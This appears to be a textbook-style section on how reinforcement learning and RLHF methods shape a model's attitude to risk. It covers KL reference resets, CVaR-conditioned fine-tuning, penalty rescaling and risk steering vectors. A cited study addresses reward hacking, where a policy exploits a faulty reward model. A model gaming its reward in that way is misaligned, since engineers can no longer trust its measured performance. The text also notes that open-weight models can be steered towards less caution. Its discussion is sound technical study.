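Another idea is to replace the reference policy during training with a copy of the agent. This makes it look as though the agent gradually leaves the demonstrator behind. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why it does not. If each round of training reaches its best policy, each round multiplies an action's probability by exp(r(a)/β) and rescales. After k rounds, the policy is

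P(a) = Q(a) · exp(k · r(a)/β) / Z

where Q is still the original reference policy. This is the best policy for a single round with penalty strength β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 therefore give the same result as one round at β = 0.1, and the reckless student's odds of gambling remain 441 times the cautious student's.

Resetting has other benefits that this formula does not explain. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. A model with a billion parameters beat the human-written summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a fixed reference policy. Lowering β, either from the start or gradually, did not work as well as resetting.

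The proposed explanation is that long training between resets settled the policy in a flat region, where small changes to its weights barely change its reward. The reward model was more accurate in such regions. Resets may therefore protect against a faulty reward, but they do not correct the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

The same work also drops the reference policy and instead penalises the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the reward changes with the model's weights. In a test with a three-billion-parameter model, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the model's answers over a standard set 59% of the time with this penalty, 53% with a KL penalty and 44% with neither.

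Without a reference policy in the objective, the demonstrator can influence the agent only through its starting weights. After enough training, the safety level comes mainly from the reward, so it reflects the engineers' choice only if the reward properly accounts for danger. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a flat region can still be wrong. They also measured the answers' quality but not their caution.

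### Cancelling a known bias

If engineers know how likely the reference policy is to gamble, they can offset its bias by adjusting the reward. The cautious demonstrator's odds of gambling are 1:49. Adding β · ln 49, or about 3.9β, to the reward for gambling makes the student behave as if the reference policy gambled half the time. At β = 0.5, the bonus is 1.95 points. For the reckless demonstrator, the engineers would subtract β · ln 9, or 1.10 points at the same β.

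With these corrections, both students take the good gamble 80% of the time and the bad one 35%. They pass the first half of the test exactly. The engineers can choose a different level by changing the target. For example, to imitate a reference policy that gambles 10% of the time, they would add only 1.7β for the cautious demonstrator.

Engineers seldom know the bias well enough to correct for it. Suppose they watch the cautious demonstrator make 200 decisions and count four gambles. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. After a correction of 3.9β, the student would behave as if the reference policy gambled between 21% and 72% of the time. The engineers would also need a separate correction for each kind of situation, including those the records hardly cover.

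They also need to know which part of the behaviour is a bias, and they cannot tell this from the frequency alone. A demonstrator who avoids the bad gamble is right to do so, and a correction that cancels this caution makes the agent worse.

Cancelling all of the reference policy's influence would also be a mistake. Adding −β · ln Q(a) to the reward of every action does this, and so removes the influence that keeps a language model fluent. A string of nonsense with a reference probability of 10^−100 would receive a bonus of about 230β.

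### A caution setting in the finished model

All these methods fix the agent's attitude to risk during training, although a medical assistant and a tool for writing fiction may need different levels of caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes the desired CVaR level α as an input. A lower α should make the model more cautious.

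The method uses another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR at level α = the largest value, over all thresholds η, of η − (1/α) · average of max(η − score, 0)

For the good gamble at α = 0.2, the best threshold is 3. Disasters fall 13 points short of it and happen 10% of the time, so the average shortfall is 1.3 and the CVaR is 3 − (1/0.2) · 1.3 = −3.5, as before.

Each training step draws some prompts and a random α for each. The model writes several answers to each prompt at that α, and a separate network predicts the threshold η. Answers above η all count equally, while answers below it lose value in proportion to their shortfall divided by α. The model and the threshold network then both take a small step that raises the estimated CVaR.

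The model also needs a way to respond to α. Liu and colleagues' preferred version stores five sets of adjustments to some of the model's weights, and a small network uses α to set the proportions in which they are mixed. These additions increased the parameter count by about 1% and the training time by 8%.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Training used levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests used levels in between. The table gives average scores, where higher is better, over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers on two tasks. One task rewards harmless answers, and the other rewards positive film reviews.

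| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Prompt stating the risk level | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained only for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
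| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performed nearly as well as separate models trained for each safety level. Telling the original model to be careful was much less effective. Liu and colleagues report similar results with models of 2.8 and 8 billion parameters.

However, the choice of safety level made little difference on the harmlessness task. The model trained only for the worst 10% of answers did almost as well as the others at both levels, so caution barely lowered the score, as expected when the score measures harm but not helpfulness. The film reviews show more of a trade-off, but the standard deviations there were about 0.2, as large as many of the differences.

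Even with this setting, the model still depends on its reference policy, because its objective keeps the KL penalty inside the CVaR, as in risk-averse RLHF. The cautious and reckless students would therefore be just as far apart at α = 0.8. Since the same α can give two models very different safety levels, engineers would have to measure each model's behaviour before relying on the number.

### Changing the penalty strength after training

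Engineers can also change the effect of β without retraining, by combining the outputs of the reference policy and the trained agent. For each action they compute

ln Q(a) + m · ( ln P(a) − ln Q(a) )

and turn the results back into probabilities. If P is the best policy at penalty strength β, the combination is the best policy at β/m. With m = 2, the cautious student trained at β = 0.5 takes the good gamble 25% of the time instead of 7.6%, exactly as if β had been 0.25. For a language model the rule is exact when it applies to whole answers, but only approximate when it applies token by token.

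Here too the students' odds of gambling stay 441 times apart. The reward favours the good gamble, so no positive m brings the reckless student's rate of taking it below 90%. No positive m brings the cautious student's rate of taking the bad gamble above 2%, because the reward disfavours that gamble. The adjustment controls the weight of the reward relative to the demonstrator's influence, so it can set the safety level the engineers want only when the reward shifts the student's behaviour towards that level.

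Liu and colleagues tested a related technique that blends the outputs of two models trained at neighbouring CVaR levels. On the harmlessness task, the blend scored 7.20 over the worst 20% of answers, compared with 8.54 for the adjustable model. They explain that a blend is limited to behaviour the two models support, so it cannot easily produce behaviour suited to a level in between.

### Steering a model from inside

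A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activity while it runs. Zhu and colleagues built one for attitudes to risk in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They asked the model to choose between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100, 3,000 times in all. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a new random one. The gambles the model chose showed which mixtures of prizes it preferred.

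The researchers then asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it and recorded its internal activity. They used regression to find the pattern of activity that best predicted these preferences, and used it as the steering vector. Adding the vector made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A simpler vector, the difference between the model's activity on words such as "danger" and words such as "safety", had little effect on its choices.

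Besides gambles, the vector affected the model's ratings of how risky 150 everyday activities were and the opinions it wrote about them. When steered towards risk, the model described stealing a cable television connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. An engineer who used the vector to get bolder investment advice might therefore also make the model more relaxed about theft.

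Steering affected choices most at layer 39 of the network and risk ratings most at layer 8. This suggests that engineers might be able to adjust a model's willingness to take risks separately from its judgement of how large the risks are. In people, we can't tell from behaviour alone which of these two explains caution. But the experiments measured only answers to short questions, and nobody has shown that such adjustments carry over to long tasks with real consequences.

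Steering could pass the test if engineers gave each student its own multiplier. They would measure how often each student gambles, then adjust its multiplier until it reached the chosen rate. A single multiplier would probably leave the students gambling at different rates, because their rates differ before steering.

### Missing data and the choice of level

These methods need different kinds of information, and they put the decision in different hands.

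| Method | What it needs besides demonstrations | Who can set the level |
|---|---|---|
| O-RAAC and UDAC | Recorded rewards that include bad outcomes | Engineers, before training |
| Risk-averse RLHF | A reward model that recognises bad answers | Engineers, before training |
| Limit on harm | A separate measure of harm | Whoever writes the limit |
| Several reference policies | Demonstrators on both sides of the desired level | Whoever chooses the weights |
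| Gradient penalty | A reward that accounts for danger | Whoever designs the reward |
| Reward correction | The size of the bias in each situation | Engineers, before training |
| Adjustable CVaR level | Training over a range of levels | The developer sets the range, and users choose within it |
| Changing β after training | The outputs of both models | Whoever runs the models |
| Steering vector | Access to the model's internal activity | Anyone who has the weights |

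A cautious objective cannot make up for disasters that are missing from the records. Suppose O-RAAC learns about the good gamble from 20 recorded outcomes. There is a 27% chance that exactly one of them is a disaster. In that case, the worst tenth consists of one disaster and one win, and the estimated CVaR is −3.5 instead of −10. If none of them is a disaster, the estimate is 3, and the agent gambles even though its objective considers only the worst tenth of cases.

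Narrow records may also contain no examples of safe behaviour. If every recorded driver entered a junction at speed, O-RAAC's correction may be too small to stop the car. Deleting unsafe steps, as in the offline experiments by Li and colleagues, works only if the remaining data include safe behaviour. Unlike the methods in the table, the imitator that asks for help can get the missing example from a person.

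Language models can generate new answers during training, and these can reveal some failures that are missing from the demonstrations. But the reward model has to give those failures low scores, and the language model has to produce the safer answer often enough for training to reinforce it.

Liu and colleagues warn that people could use their method to make a model less careful. They recommend that the operator of a medical, legal or emergency service allow only a tested range of safety levels, record which ones people choose, and keep separate safety filters and human oversight. An operator can enforce these rules only on a service it runs, because anyone with the weights of an open model can apply a steering vector in either direction.

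There is no generally accepted way to choose α. Liu and colleagues note that studies of energy systems often use values from 0.1 down to 0.01, and that other fields rely on regulation or compare several values. They suggest that future work could estimate α from people's choices, as a study of human decision-making has done. That would make α depend on the demonstrator's attitude to risk again. If the demonstrator had misjudged the odds rather than disliked risk, fitting α to their choices would build that mistake into the setting.
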